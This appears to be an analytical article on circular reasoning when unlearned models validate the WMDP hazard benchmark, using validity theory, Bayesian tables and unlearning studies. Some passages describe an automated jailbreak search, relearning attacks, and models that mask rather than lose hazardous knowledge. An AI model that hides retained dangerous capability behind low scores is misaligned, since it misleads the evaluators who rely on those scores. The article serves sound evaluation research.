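# Circular group definitions in validating AI hazard benchmarks

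## Testing a hazard benchmark on groups known to differ

A hazard benchmark is a set of questions or tasks meant to measure an AI model's ability to help cause serious harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Developers report benchmark scores when they judge how dangerous a new model is, so it matters whether the scores reflect that ability. One common check is known-groups validation, in which researchers give the benchmark to groups already known to differ in what it should measure and see whether their scores differ too. This requires a group criterion, a fact or measurement that determines which group a model or person belongs to. The group definition is circular if the criterion consists of, or depends on, scores from the benchmark being validated.

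Suppose a team alters a language model to make it forget what it knows about dangerous viruses. The model's score on a benchmark of hazardous questions drops from 65% to 29%, and the team concludes that the model is now ignorant. When a sceptic later asks how anyone knows that the benchmark measures hazardous knowledge, the team answers that the altered model is ignorant and scores low. This is circular, because the low score was the team's only reason for thinking the model ignorant. The team would have seen the same drop and drawn the same conclusions if the alteration had only disrupted the model's handling of multiple-choice questions.

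Researchers commonly use hazard benchmarks to judge whether a model has forgotten hazardous knowledge. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), a paper on making models forget, treats accuracy on one such benchmark as showing whether a model "has truly forgotten the sensitive knowledge". That may be a reasonable convention for comparing methods, but the reasoning becomes circular when someone offers the same fall in score as evidence that the benchmark is valid.

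### Why hazard benchmarks are proxies

Nobody can check a hazard benchmark by comparing its scores with real attacks. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that ethics and security rule out direct tests of tasks like developing a biological weapon. Researchers have to use safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones as proxies, and success on these does not always predict what happens outside the study. As a partial remedy, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues propose first showing that a proxy task predicts performance on other, similar tasks. They suggest a threshold of R² above 0.25 on new data, which means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in those data. Applying the result to the dangerous task would still be an extrapolation.

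Some kinds of evidence are stronger than benchmarks but cost more. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, a post by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ranks evidence in four tiers, from weakest to strongest: theoretical argument, benchmarks and similar evaluations, "uplift" studies in which people attempt real laboratory work with and without AI, and actual incidents. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a well-powered uplift study costs millions and may be out of date when the next models appear. Even an incident might be inconclusive, because investigators would have to work out whether the attacker could have managed without AI. SecureBio argues that benchmarks are the best evidence that is both cheap and repeatable, but concedes that the link between their scores and potential harm is poorly understood.

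Researchers can also compare a new benchmark with one they already trust, but for AI there may be no trusted benchmark. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, observe that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated this way. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same nominal subject often ranked the models quite differently. The benchmarks might be bad, or their makers might mean different things by the same word, and the correlations alone cannot show which. Known-groups validation avoids this problem because it needs no second trusted test, but it does need groups that somebody has good reason to think are different.

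### Where known-groups validation comes from

The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic account of validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Validity is roughly the degree to which evidence supports what people infer from a test score. In their view, researchers validate an inference rather than the test itself, so the same test can be valid for one use and invalid for another.

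They distinguished four kinds of validation. In predictive and concurrent validation, an investigator correlates test scores with an independent measure of the outcome of interest, taken later or at about the same time, respectively. Content validation asks whether the questions fairly sample a defined body of material. Construct validation applies when no outcome or body of material fully defines the quality that the test should measure. A construct is the attribute that testers suppose the scores reflect, such as anxiety or intelligence. The ability to help cause mass harm is clearly a construct, since testers cannot observe the outcome that would define it.

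Cronbach and Meehl proposed a way to validate a test of something that cannot be observed directly: write down what else should be true if the test measures the construct, then check whether it is. They called these expected relations a nomological network. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that this is also the best available framework for language models, partly because it does not require proof that a model possesses "reasoning" as a real inner attribute.

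A difference between groups is one of the relations that a network can predict. Cronbach and Meehl's example is a questionnaire on attitudes toward the church, which Thurstone and Chave supported by showing that church members and people who did not go to church scored differently. Attendance is not the same as the attitude the questionnaire was meant to measure, but something would have been badly wrong if the two groups had scored alike. Strokengine's *Known groups method*, a short entry for clinicians, gives the modern textbook version, in which people known to be depressed should score higher on a depression scale than people known not to be.

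A pass shows only that one prediction held, and any other difference between the groups could have produced the same result. Virologists know more about viruses than novices do, but they also have more general scientific training and more practice at taking exams, so a test of general science would separate the two groups as well. For this reason, Cronbach and Meehl gave more weight to many successful predictions of different kinds than to a few similar ones. They also warned that a test that matched the group labels almost perfectly would be suspect, because members of real groups overlap (some people who never attend church think well of it). They were similarly suspicious of an intelligence-test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren.

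Failure to find the predicted difference is also ambiguous. Cronbach and Meehl gave three possible explanations: the test may not measure the construct, the theory that predicted the difference may be wrong, or the study may have tested the prediction poorly. If experts do no better than novices on a hazard benchmark, for example, the questions may be bad, the experts may work in a different field from the one the questions cover, or the novices may have looked up the answers.

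Investigators can also produce the difference between groups themselves, which is the variant closest to what AI researchers do. Porteus gave his maze test to patients who had undergone brain surgery. They did worse on the maze but no worse on conventional verbal tests, and Porteus took this as evidence that the maze was the better measure of planning. Cronbach and Meehl cautioned that when coaching raises pupils' test scores, the result supports the test if their schoolwork also improves and counts against it if their schoolwork stays the same. A treatment that lowers scores without reducing the underlying ability also counts against the test. In both the surgery and coaching examples, the investigator has to know something besides the test score, such as the fact of the surgery or the quality of the schoolwork.

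### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the evidence about circular groups concerns one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it in *The WMDP Benchmark* as a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They came from the Center for AI Safety, the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The work cost more than $200,000.

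The authors began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would have to take. The biology model runs from the idea for an attack through a repeated cycle of designing, building and testing an agent. The cybersecurity model has four stages: reconnaissance, finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. About two thirds of the original cybersecurity questions concern the second stage, which the authors considered the hardest for attackers. The chemistry model runs from obtaining materials to deploying a finished weapon.

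The questions leave out the most dangerous knowledge, because a public list of it would help attackers. Li and colleagues chose material that comes before that knowledge, is close to it or forms a component of it, and they removed questions that experts flagged as sensitive. WMDP is therefore a valid proxy for hazard only if its scores reflect knowledge of this neighbouring material and that knowledge correlates with the ability to do harm.

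Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. A model that knew the answers to a fifth of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would score about 40%. The standard procedure takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Every model gets a score this way, including one that would refuse the question in conversation or one too damaged to write a sentence.

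The early text gives 4,157 questions (1,520 in biology, 2,225 in cybersecurity and 412 in chemistry), while the later releases have 3,668. According to the project's notes, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the maintainers revised the set in April 2024 after people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI raised problems. They dropped some cybersecurity questions for excessive length and some biology questions for "insufficient dual-use potential". Comparing experts with novices might never have exposed the biology questions that weren't hazardous enough, since biologists would probably do better on harmless biology questions too.

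Li and colleagues intended WMDP both to measure hazardous knowledge in language models and to serve as a target for methods that remove such knowledge. These purposes may conflict. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) thought that many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz more than real laboratory work, possibly because its makers had designed it with removal in mind.

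Li and colleagues did not treat a high score as proof of danger, because a model that does well may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. They put more trust in low scores, which they took to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. Results from low-knowledge groups have to support this inference from low scores.

### The groups that researchers compare

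When the groups are made up of people, experts should outscore novices, provided that "expert" is defined. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, lists precisely specified human baselines as one of its design principles. Experts can still score low. Ho and Berg cite a virology test on which expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas.

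The other groups consist of models. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Whoever does this supplies a forget set, the documents or questions that specify what to remove, and trains the model further until it stops reproducing that content. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) describe the usual aim, which is for the model to behave as if it had never trained on the forget set while keeping its other abilities. Some unlearning benchmarks come with a second model that was trained without the forget set, and researchers use it as the standard to match.

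The WMDP paper built its forget sets from text on the same topics as the questions. For biology, it used the scientific papers the question writers had worked from. For cybersecurity, it collected passages from GitHub by keyword and kept those that a language model rated 9 or 10 out of 10 for offensive technical detail. The paper's own unlearning method first records how a model's internal activity differs between a prompt that calls it a novice in a subject and one that calls it an expert. It then trains the model to shift toward the novice pattern on the forget set and to stay as it was on ordinary encyclopedia text. Afterward, scores on biology and cybersecurity fell close to chance.

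In data filtering, developers remove documents on a topic before they train the model, so that it never learns from them. Li and colleagues mention the approach only in passing, objecting that most users have no say in how a model is trained and that later training can put the knowledge back. But filtering is useful for validation because, before anyone runs the benchmark, a developer can describe what the training data included and excluded. Filtering also produces something close to the comparison model that unlearning researchers would want for WMDP, one never trained on the material. A filtered model may still be wrongly labeled as lacking the knowledge, since a filter may miss documents and a model may piece together an answer from what remains.

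Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower body of text, can create a high-knowledge group if the text concerns the hazard. Researchers also use it as a recovery test, to see whether limited further training restores knowledge that an unlearned model has supposedly lost. Li and colleagues did this with one of their own models, and its cybersecurity score recovered.

Thurstone and Chave knew who went to church without looking at the questionnaire. Similarly, a work history can identify a virologist, and a record of training data can identify a filtered model. An unlearned model has a record of the unlearning procedure, but that record doesn't show whether the procedure removed the knowledge, and the usual evidence for that is the benchmark score. So in any comparison of this kind, it matters how each group came to be "known".

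## Why a group defined by its score says nothing about the test

When an unlearned model scores low on WMDP, two separate claims are at stake. The first is that the intervention removed the knowledge (U). The second is that the test measures that knowledge (V), so the score falls when the knowledge is removed and holds steady when it remains. Developers need to establish U to know whether their method worked, and anyone who wants to rely on the benchmark needs to establish V. Often the only evidence for either claim is that the score dropped.

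For someone who already accepts V, the drop is good evidence for U, much as a lower reading on a sound thermometer is good evidence that the room has cooled. For someone who already accepts U, the drop is evidence for V, because the score fell when the knowledge was removed. The reasoning becomes circular when one person makes both inferences in turn, as the team that made its model forget about dangerous viruses did, because V is then both the first premise and the conclusion.

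The sociologist Harry Collins described the same circle in physics and called it the experimenters' regress. As *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin, 1999) summarises it, a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus gives, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. Collins's example was the search for gravitational waves. Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether the waves were there, but they could not tell whether a detector was good without knowing whether the waves were there. One way to break the circle is to calibrate the apparatus by feeding it a signal of known size.

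The equivalent for a hazard benchmark would be a model that certainly lacks the knowledge, but such models are hard to obtain. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, explains that retraining a large language model from scratch without the forget set would take too much computing, so researchers use proxy measures that do not verify removal. They then use the benchmark score in place of U. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) says of WMDP's biology questions, "Lower accuracy implies more successful forgetting". *EvoMU* (2026) defines its forgetting score as one minus accuracy on those questions, so any fall in accuracy counts as forgetting, regardless of what happened inside the model.

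### A random score that separates its groups perfectly

Defining groups by their scores can make even a worthless test look valid. Suppose a computer gives each of 1,000 models a random score from a normal distribution. An investigator calls the top half "knowledgeable" and the bottom half "ignorant", then checks whether the score distinguishes the two groups. It does so perfectly, because the investigator defined the groups so that every model in the top half outscores every model in the bottom half.

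The gap between the averages is also large. In a normal distribution, the mean of the upper half lies √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard deviations above the centre, and the mean of the lower half lies equally far below it. The two means are therefore about 1.6 standard deviations apart, which in this example gives group averages of roughly 58 and 42. Investigators often divide such a gap by the standard deviation within each group instead. Cutting the distribution in half shrinks that standard deviation to 0.60 of the original, which raises the standardised difference to about 2.6. By a common convention, a standardised difference of 0.8 counts as a large effect.

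Neuroscientists call this kind of error "double dipping". In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) describe a study of nerve cells in which a treatment has no overall effect. The researchers sort the cells by their activity before the treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones quieter. Noise alone could produce this pattern, because cells that happened to be unusually quiet at the first reading will tend to look more ordinary at the second. Makin and Orban de Xivry consider sorting legitimate when the result would be statistically independent of the sorting criterion if there were no real effect.

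One remedy is to define the groups on one set of data and compare them on another. This would expose a random score, because the "knowledgeable" and "ignorant" groups would differ only by chance on the second set. But a difference that persists in new data rules out only chance. If the score measured skill at multiple-choice exams, models grouped by their answers to half the questions would also differ on the other half, and would differ again if retested a month later. The investigator would know that the score measures something stable, but would still have no evidence that it measures hazardous knowledge.

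Unlearning studies usually compare one model before and after an intervention, so they don't split a group of models at the median score. Selection by score happens when developers produce several altered versions, keep those that score low, and describe them as lacking the knowledge being tested.

### What a drop in score does to each claim

Scores on real benchmarks are not random, so a drop may be evidence that the intervention worked. Bayes's rule can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is. Suppose U (the intervention removed the knowledge) and V (the test is valid) each start at 50% and are independent, so that learning whether the test is valid would not change anyone's opinion of the intervention. If both claims are true, the score will probably drop, say with probability 0.9. If the test is valid but the knowledge is still there, the probability of a drop is 0.1. If the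 test is invalid, the score moves for reasons unrelated to the knowledge, and the probability of a drop is 0.5.

| Case | Before the drop | Chance of a drop | After the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| U and V both hold | 25% | 0.9 | 45% |
| V holds, U fails | 25% | 0.1 | 5% |
| U holds, V fails | 25% | 0.5 | 25% |
| Neither holds | 25% | 0.5 | 25% |

The last column is each starting figure multiplied by its chance of a drop and divided by the overall chance of a drop, 0.5. The two cases in which the test is valid still add up to 50%, so the probability of V is unchanged. The probability of U has risen to 70% overall, and to 90% among the cases where V holds, but it has stayed at 50% where V fails. The drop is therefore evidence about the intervention in proportion to how much an observer already trusted the test, and it gives no observer any evidence about the test itself.

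Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, analyse a general version of this problem. In their model, an instrument that is either fully reliable or no better than a randomiser gives a favourable report on a hypothesis. In their numerical example, one such report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 62.5%. The probability that the instrument is reliable stays at 50%, because a randomiser would have given that report as often as a reliable instrument.

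V stays at 50% in the table only because of the drop rate assumed for an invalid test. If scores on an invalid test dropped only 20% of the time, a drop would raise V to 71%. If they dropped 80% of the time, a drop would lower V to 38%. The dispute about V therefore depends largely on how often scores would fall even if the test were invalid. A low rate is hard to defend, because unlearning methods are designed to make a model stop answering certain questions correctly.

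Outside evidence about U changes the calculation. Suppose the developers had good grounds, before anyone ran the benchmark, for putting U at 95%. If the test is valid, the chance of a drop is now 0.95 × 0.9 plus 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.86. If it is invalid, the chance is still 0.5. The same drop now raises the probability of V from 50% to about 63%, though it would raise it less if the grounds for U depended partly on the benchmark score. The gain is modest, and better evidence about U would add little, since complete certainty about U would bring the probability of V only to 64%. To raise it further, the developers would have to rule out the other reasons a score might fall.

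Researchers can also destroy the evidence by tuning. If they adjust a method until the score falls, and have enough settings to try, a drop is about equally likely in all four cases. The drop then cannot favour one explanation over another, so every row of the table ends at its starting value, even when the outside evidence for U is excellent. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes an ordinary search over settings. Its method redirects a model's internal activity while the model runs, and requires choosing which layer to alter and how strongly. The researchers swept through candidate pairs of settings with one evaluation for each, and reported that the score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 43.10% to 26.47%. A sweep is a sensible way to find a good method, but to the extent that the benchmark score guides it, the final drop reflects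 the search and provides little evidence about V.

More drops don't help either. If ten unrelated methods each lower the score, with the chances given in the table, V is still 50%. If the chance of a drop on an invalid test is 0.6 instead of 0.5, ten drops reduce V to about 14%, because repeated drops suggest that the score falls easily. Bovens and Hartmann found a related effect. When a doubtful instrument gives a second favourable report, this time about a different consequence of the hypothesis, confidence in the hypothesis can fall. This happens mostly when the instrument was suspect from the start, when a broken instrument would tend to give favourable reports, and when the tests are weak.

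### Whether the two claims can support each other

A defender of the benchmark might reply that this is too strict. U and V are consistent with each other, together they would lead us to expect the observed drop, and much of science rests on beliefs that support each other. Philosophers call the view that such mutual support can justify beliefs coherentism. According to Bovens and Olsson (2000), in *Coherentism, reliability and Bayesian networks*, its central claim is that the coherence of our information can justify believing it, even if the independent processes that supply it are of doubtful quality.

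The reply is partly right. In the table, the drop raises the probability that U and V both hold from 25% to 45%, which probably explains why the reasoning feels persuasive. But all 20 points come from the case in which the test is valid and the intervention failed. The probabilities of the two cases in which the test is invalid are unchanged, so the drop doesn't make the test any more likely to be valid.

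The coherentist claim also concerns independent processes, and here there is only one. Two unreliable witnesses who tell the same story without having spoken to each other are more believable than either would be alone. A single benchmark score is still only one piece of evidence when it is used to judge both the model and the benchmark.

Cronbach and Meehl defended a kind of bootstrapping in which an instrument comes to be trusted over the criterion that first supported it. Their example is the thermometer. People first judged temperature by touch, and they had reason to take the height of a mercury column seriously because it roughly agreed with touch. The thermometer then proved better than touch: different observers got the same reading, samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading each time, and the readings were almost linearly related to the pressure of a gas. Eventually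 a theory of heat explained why mercury expands. By then, disagreement with touch was no longer a reason to reject a thermometer. This bootstrapping was legitimate because the results on melting points and gas pressure could have counted against the thermometer. A benchmark and an unlearning method supported only by each other have had no such independent check.

Coherence is also a poor guide because a less welcome explanation is just as coherent. The method may have disrupted the model's answering on this topic, or in this format, and left the knowledge in place. The score would fall by the same amount, but U would be false, and the score would have been tracking something other than knowledge.

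The usual defence is that the damage was selective. In the activation-redirection experiment, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. Freiesleben, following Cronbach and Meehl, calls this kind of comparison discriminant analysis, a check that a benchmark does not also measure abilities unrelated to its target. It rules out some rival explanations, such as the model having lost the general ability to choose among four letters, because the model would then have failed MMLU too. It does not rule out a model that answers normally until a question looks like one about viruses or computer attacks and then fails. Most unlearning methods, including the WMDP paper's, train models to do something close to that.

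Several experiments suggest that the rival explanation, disruption, is more than a logical possibility. *Leak@$k$* (2025) added a fifth option to WMDP's biology questions, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time. This rose to 62.5% after unlearning with the WMDP paper's own method, and to 94.2% after negative preference optimisation, which trains a model away from the forget-set answers. The standard test has no fifth option, so a model with this new tendency must still end up with one of the four letters. A model that had lost the knowledge might also choose the apology, so the result does not settle which explanation is right. The paper also prints answers from the second unlearned model that consist of placeholder symbols or gibberish, and concludes that the method "effectively removes target knowledge", but such answers fit disruption at least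 as well.

The result also depends on how researchers read off a model's answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, compared an original model with versions unlearned by the same two methods. For each WMDP question, they searched for the shortest added text that would make each model answer correctly, and counted a short enough text as a success. When the model only had to rank the correct letter above the other three, the unlearned versions did slightly worse than the original. When the letter had to beat every other word or symbol the model could produce, they did far worse. When the model had to write out the answer, the WMDP paper's method still lowered success on biology and cybersecurity, but negative preference optimisation tended to raise it above the original. Defining the "ignorant" group by one of these procedures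 would therefore include a model that another procedure would leave out.

Other work finds that models retain the knowledge in forms not used in the unlearning training. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), researchers made a model forget facts about invented authors. The model often failed to name the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, but when the researchers supplied the opening words of the answer, up to the name, it produced the name about 90% of the time. They concluded that unlearning had mostly suppressed the sentence pattern. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) calls this dependence on form "Form-Dependent Bias". It tested facts about 200 well-known people using direct questions, fill-in-the-blank items and multiple choice, and found that models that forgot facts in the trained form largely retained them in other forms. In *Can Scientific Claims Be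 Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning and far fewer on differently worded questions about the same claims. They also made more errors on true-or-false items than on multiple-choice ones, so the apparent amount of forgetting depended on the question format.

The evidence for disruption by topic is weaker. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined which words in a question a model relied on before and after unlearning. Where the model seemed to have forgotten, it had stopped focusing on the keywords that used to lead it to the answer, but the paper leaves open whether the knowledge itself was gone. The effect was smaller on WMDP, which the paper attributes to the multiple-choice format. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports a cruder failure in some unlearned models. When asked to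 reply "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" about facts related to the forgotten ones, they gave replies outside the three options, which the researchers had to put in a new category.

Many of these experiments used invented authors or famous people, and only some used WMDP. They do not show that disruption explains any particular drop on a hazard benchmark, but they show that scores can fall while knowledge remains, often enough that the 0.5 in the table seems too favorable to the benchmark.

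### When the groups fail to separate

If U and V are both true, the score should drop. A drop would not prove both, because it could have other explanations, but if the score stays up, it is hard to maintain that both are true. In the example, the absence of a drop lowers the probability that both claims hold from 25% to 5%, without any outside evidence. The developers may not know which claim is wrong, but they can no longer comfortably say both that their method works and that the benchmark is valid.

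When an expected drop in score is missing, telling whether the test or the group is at fault requires knowing about one of them. If the probability that the group has the loss (U) starts at 50%, a missing drop lowers it to 30% and leaves the probability that the test is valid (V) at 50%. If the loss is well documented and U starts at 95%, a missing drop lowers V from 50% to about 22%, whereas a drop would have raised it only to 63%. The missing drop has the larger effect because a valid test would very probably have registered the loss, while an invalid test might or might not have shown a drop.

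Cronbach and Meehl gave the example of an inkblot sign that theory predicts will be more common among paranoid patients, but that turns out not to be. The result shows only that the bridge between the sign and the theory is undependable, and they wrote that nobody can use it "unless one end is placed on solider ground".

For WMDP, some of the weakness lies in the intervention. Hu and colleagues checked whether the forget sets cover the material in the questions by taking the longer words from each correct answer and searching for them in the forget-set text. At least one word appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. They concluded that a substantial share of the questions depend on knowledge from outside those texts. A model could lose everything in the cybersecurity forget set and still answer many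 of the questions, so a score that stayed high would be weak evidence against the benchmark. The questions could equally be at fault. If a model can pick out the correct option without reading the question, removing its knowledge of the subject need not lower its score.

Known-groups validation can support a benchmark only if the groups could have turned out to have similar scores. When researchers use the benchmark score to assign models to groups, the groups will differ in score whatever the benchmark measures, so the difference is not evidence that the benchmark is valid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, asks researchers to state the intended interpretation, the population and the testing procedure before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in capability. For known-groups validation, that means recording which models count as ignorant, and why,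 before seeing their scores.

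## Unlearned models labelled by the benchmark they are used to validate

Li and colleagues released WMDP in 2024 and, in the same paper, presented an unlearning method that they evaluated with the benchmark. They wanted to reduce a model's ability to answer questions about hazardous topics, such as making anthrax, without affecting its answers on harmless ones, such as growing yeast. They defined success as lower accuracy on WMDP with little change on general tests, so a model counts as having lost the knowledge once its WMDP score has fallen.

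They did take one precaution. Their method never trains on the WMDP questions, because they wanted it to remove a whole domain of knowledge from a limited sample of text. But because the biology forget set came from the question writers' own sources, the training targeted much of the same material as the exam. (The match is looser in cybersecurity, as Hu and colleagues later found.)

The paper also uses the drop in WMDP scores after unlearning to support the benchmark itself. In explaining WMDP's design, Li and colleagues say they demonstrate that "models with lower performance on WMDP are less capable for malicious use". The experiment they cite compared two models before and after unlearning. The low-scoring models were the unlearned ones, and their WMDP scores were the main evidence that unlearning had worked. How strongly the experiment supports the benchmark therefore depends on the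 other evidence about those models.

### What happened to the unlearned models

Li and colleagues used two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. They applied unlearning to biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, where they were less sure that the benefits would outweigh the damage to general ability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP and on parts of MMLU, a broad academic test. Guessing would score about 25% on each.

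| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| WMDP chemistry | 44.2 | 40.5 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
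| MMLU computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |

The chemistry scores are a useful control because the questions have the same format as the others and also concern weapons, yet the scores fell by only about 4 points. Both models could evidently still answer multiple-choice questions. They could also still hold a conversation. On MT-Bench, which rates the quality of a model's replies, Zephyr-7B fell from 7.33 to 7.20 and Yi-34B from 7.65 to 7.11. The remaining rival explanation is that the models were disrupted only in biology and computer attacks.

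The losses also spread to harmless material. Zephyr-7B's score on introductory virology fell to the level of guessing. Yi-34B lost 38 points on ordinary computer security, more than twice its loss on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, although the WMDP score started much nearer to 25% and had less room to fall. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that their method removes too much. These losses also make it harder to cite the drop in WMDP scores as support for the benchmark. If a fall after unlearning showed that a test measures hazardous knowledge, MMLU's virology and computer security questions would also count as hazard benchmarks, and nobody regards them that way.

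In an appendix to the paper, Li and colleagues also applied their method to subjects unrelated to weapons, using textbooks on economics, law and physics. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 60.2% to 29.0% in economics, from 56.7% to 22.9% in law and from 38.8% to 22.2% in physics. In the law experiment, accuracy in jurisprudence, which they had meant to preserve, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. The method can apparently lower the score on almost any subject it targets. A drop is therefore decent evidence that a test covers the targeted subject, but it would be equally likely whether WMDP measured ordinary or dangerous biology.

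Li and colleagues recognised that a low score could hide surviving knowledge, and they looked for it in two ways. One was to train linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct option from a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on half the questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and they concluded that the unlearning method does not merely mask the information.

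The probe result is additional evidence because a probe doesn't depend on which letter the model chooses. It might well have detected a model that computed the answer but didn't output it. But the probes used the same questions in the same format, and a linear probe can find only information that a weighted sum can pick out. The unlearning method pushes internal activity on hazardous text away from its usual pattern, which could make an answer unreadable to a simple probe even if the knowledge survived. It also updates weights in only three neighbouring layers. These limitations don't prove that the knowledge is still there, but they make the probe result less decisive.

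The other check was an automated attack that searches for a string of text that will make a model comply with a request. Li and colleagues tried it on Yi-34B with one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, both adapted from WMDP. The original model began to answer after fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. This evidence doesn't rely on multiple-choice scores, but it comes from only two prompts. Gibberish is also an odd sign of ignorance, because someone who knew nothing about influenza would still reply in sentences.

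### The 122 withheld questions

The paper's best evidence comes from unpublished questions. While the team was building WMDP, experts flagged 122 biology questions as containing sensitive information. Li and colleagues removed these from the public set and kept them as a private test, which they gave to Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B before and after unlearning. Both times, accuracy was similar on the private and public questions, and it fell on both after unlearning. They concluded that "WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge".

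The private questions provide evidence that the public score could not, because experts chose them for their content, without regard to any model's score. They were also more hazardous than the public questions, so they could test the reasonable worry that removing the most sensitive items had left a benchmark of harmless trivia, with scores unrelated to the dangerous material. Accuracy on the private questions fell along with the public score. Had it stayed near 65%, there would have been good reason to distrust WMDP as a guide to unlearning.

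The fall in accuracy from around two thirds to around 30% is far too large to be chance, even with only 122 questions. Sampling error alone gives each accuracy a margin of about 8 points either way, so "similar" has to be a loose term.

The private questions came from the same writing project as the other set, with the same four-option format and scoring procedure, and probably drew on the same pool of scientific papers. If unlearning had left a model unable to handle multiple-choice questions about viruses, both scores would have fallen just as they did. Scores on two editions of a driving theory exam will usually agree, but that is no evidence that either exam predicts safe driving.

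The comparison also rests on only four results, two from original models and two from unlearned ones. In such a sample, any two tests on which unlearning lowers scores will look closely related. For example, across the same four results, WMDP biology scores correlate at 0.99 with scores on MMLU's harmless virology questions, so by the standard applied to the withheld questions, WMDP would also be an excellent proxy for introductory virology.

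The paper's section on the withheld questions treats the fall in accuracy as evidence that the benchmark is a good proxy, and its conclusion treats the same fall as evidence that the method "successfully removes hazardous knowledge from a private sensitive dataset". The paper therefore relies on one result to establish both that the models lost the knowledge and that the questions measure it.

The experiment also does not directly test the claim about being "less capable for malicious use", because it only had the models answer questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their discussion of limitations. They note that multiple-choice questions may miss hazards that appear only in longer tasks, and that a model may earn the same marks by memorising facts as by understanding them. They also warn that using WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning".

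WMDP's validation never depended on this experiment alone. Experts also wrote and checked its questions. This is content validation, which does not rely on any model's score, and it deserves more weight than the unlearning results.

### How later papers use the score

Most researchers use WMDP only to rank unlearning methods. The reasoning becomes circular only when someone cites the drop in scores after unlearning as evidence that the benchmark is valid. The wording of these papers still matters, because readers can easily mistake a model described as having forgotten for one known to lack the knowledge.

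*Unlearners Can Lie* explicitly adopts the strong reading, using WMDP accuracy to separate models that hide knowledge from models that have lost it. One model, trained to reply "I don't know", often refused to answer but still scored high on the multiple-choice questions, so the paper describes its knowledge as masked. Another model, trained with RMU, scored low, and the paper says that unlearning had "successfully erased the target knowledge". Later papers credit RMU to Li and colleagues. *EvoMU* describes RMU as pushing internal activity on forget-set text toward a fixed random direction, whereas the version described above pushed it toward the pattern of a novice.

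Accuracy far above chance is good evidence that a model still has knowledge, provided no shortcut leads to the answers, but accuracy near chance is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. The paper's results give some grounds for caution. The RMU model refused or expressed uncertainty on only 1.36% of the forget-set questions, slightly less often than the original model. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option and varied the layout of the question, the RMU model's rate of choosing that option varied far more than the original model's (a standard deviation of 12.13, against 1.12).

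The same paper has stronger evidence of disruption in models unlearned with negative preference optimisation and related methods. These models chose "I don't know" very often when it was always the last option, but they chose the last option about as often when the researchers replaced its text with "I like the weather in California." Once the researchers shuffled the options, the model unlearned with negative preference optimisation chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from random choice. The paper attributes the earlier preference to a strong tendency to avoid the letters A to D. The apologies that *Leak@$k$* counted with the same method may therefore also have depended more on the option's position than on its meaning.

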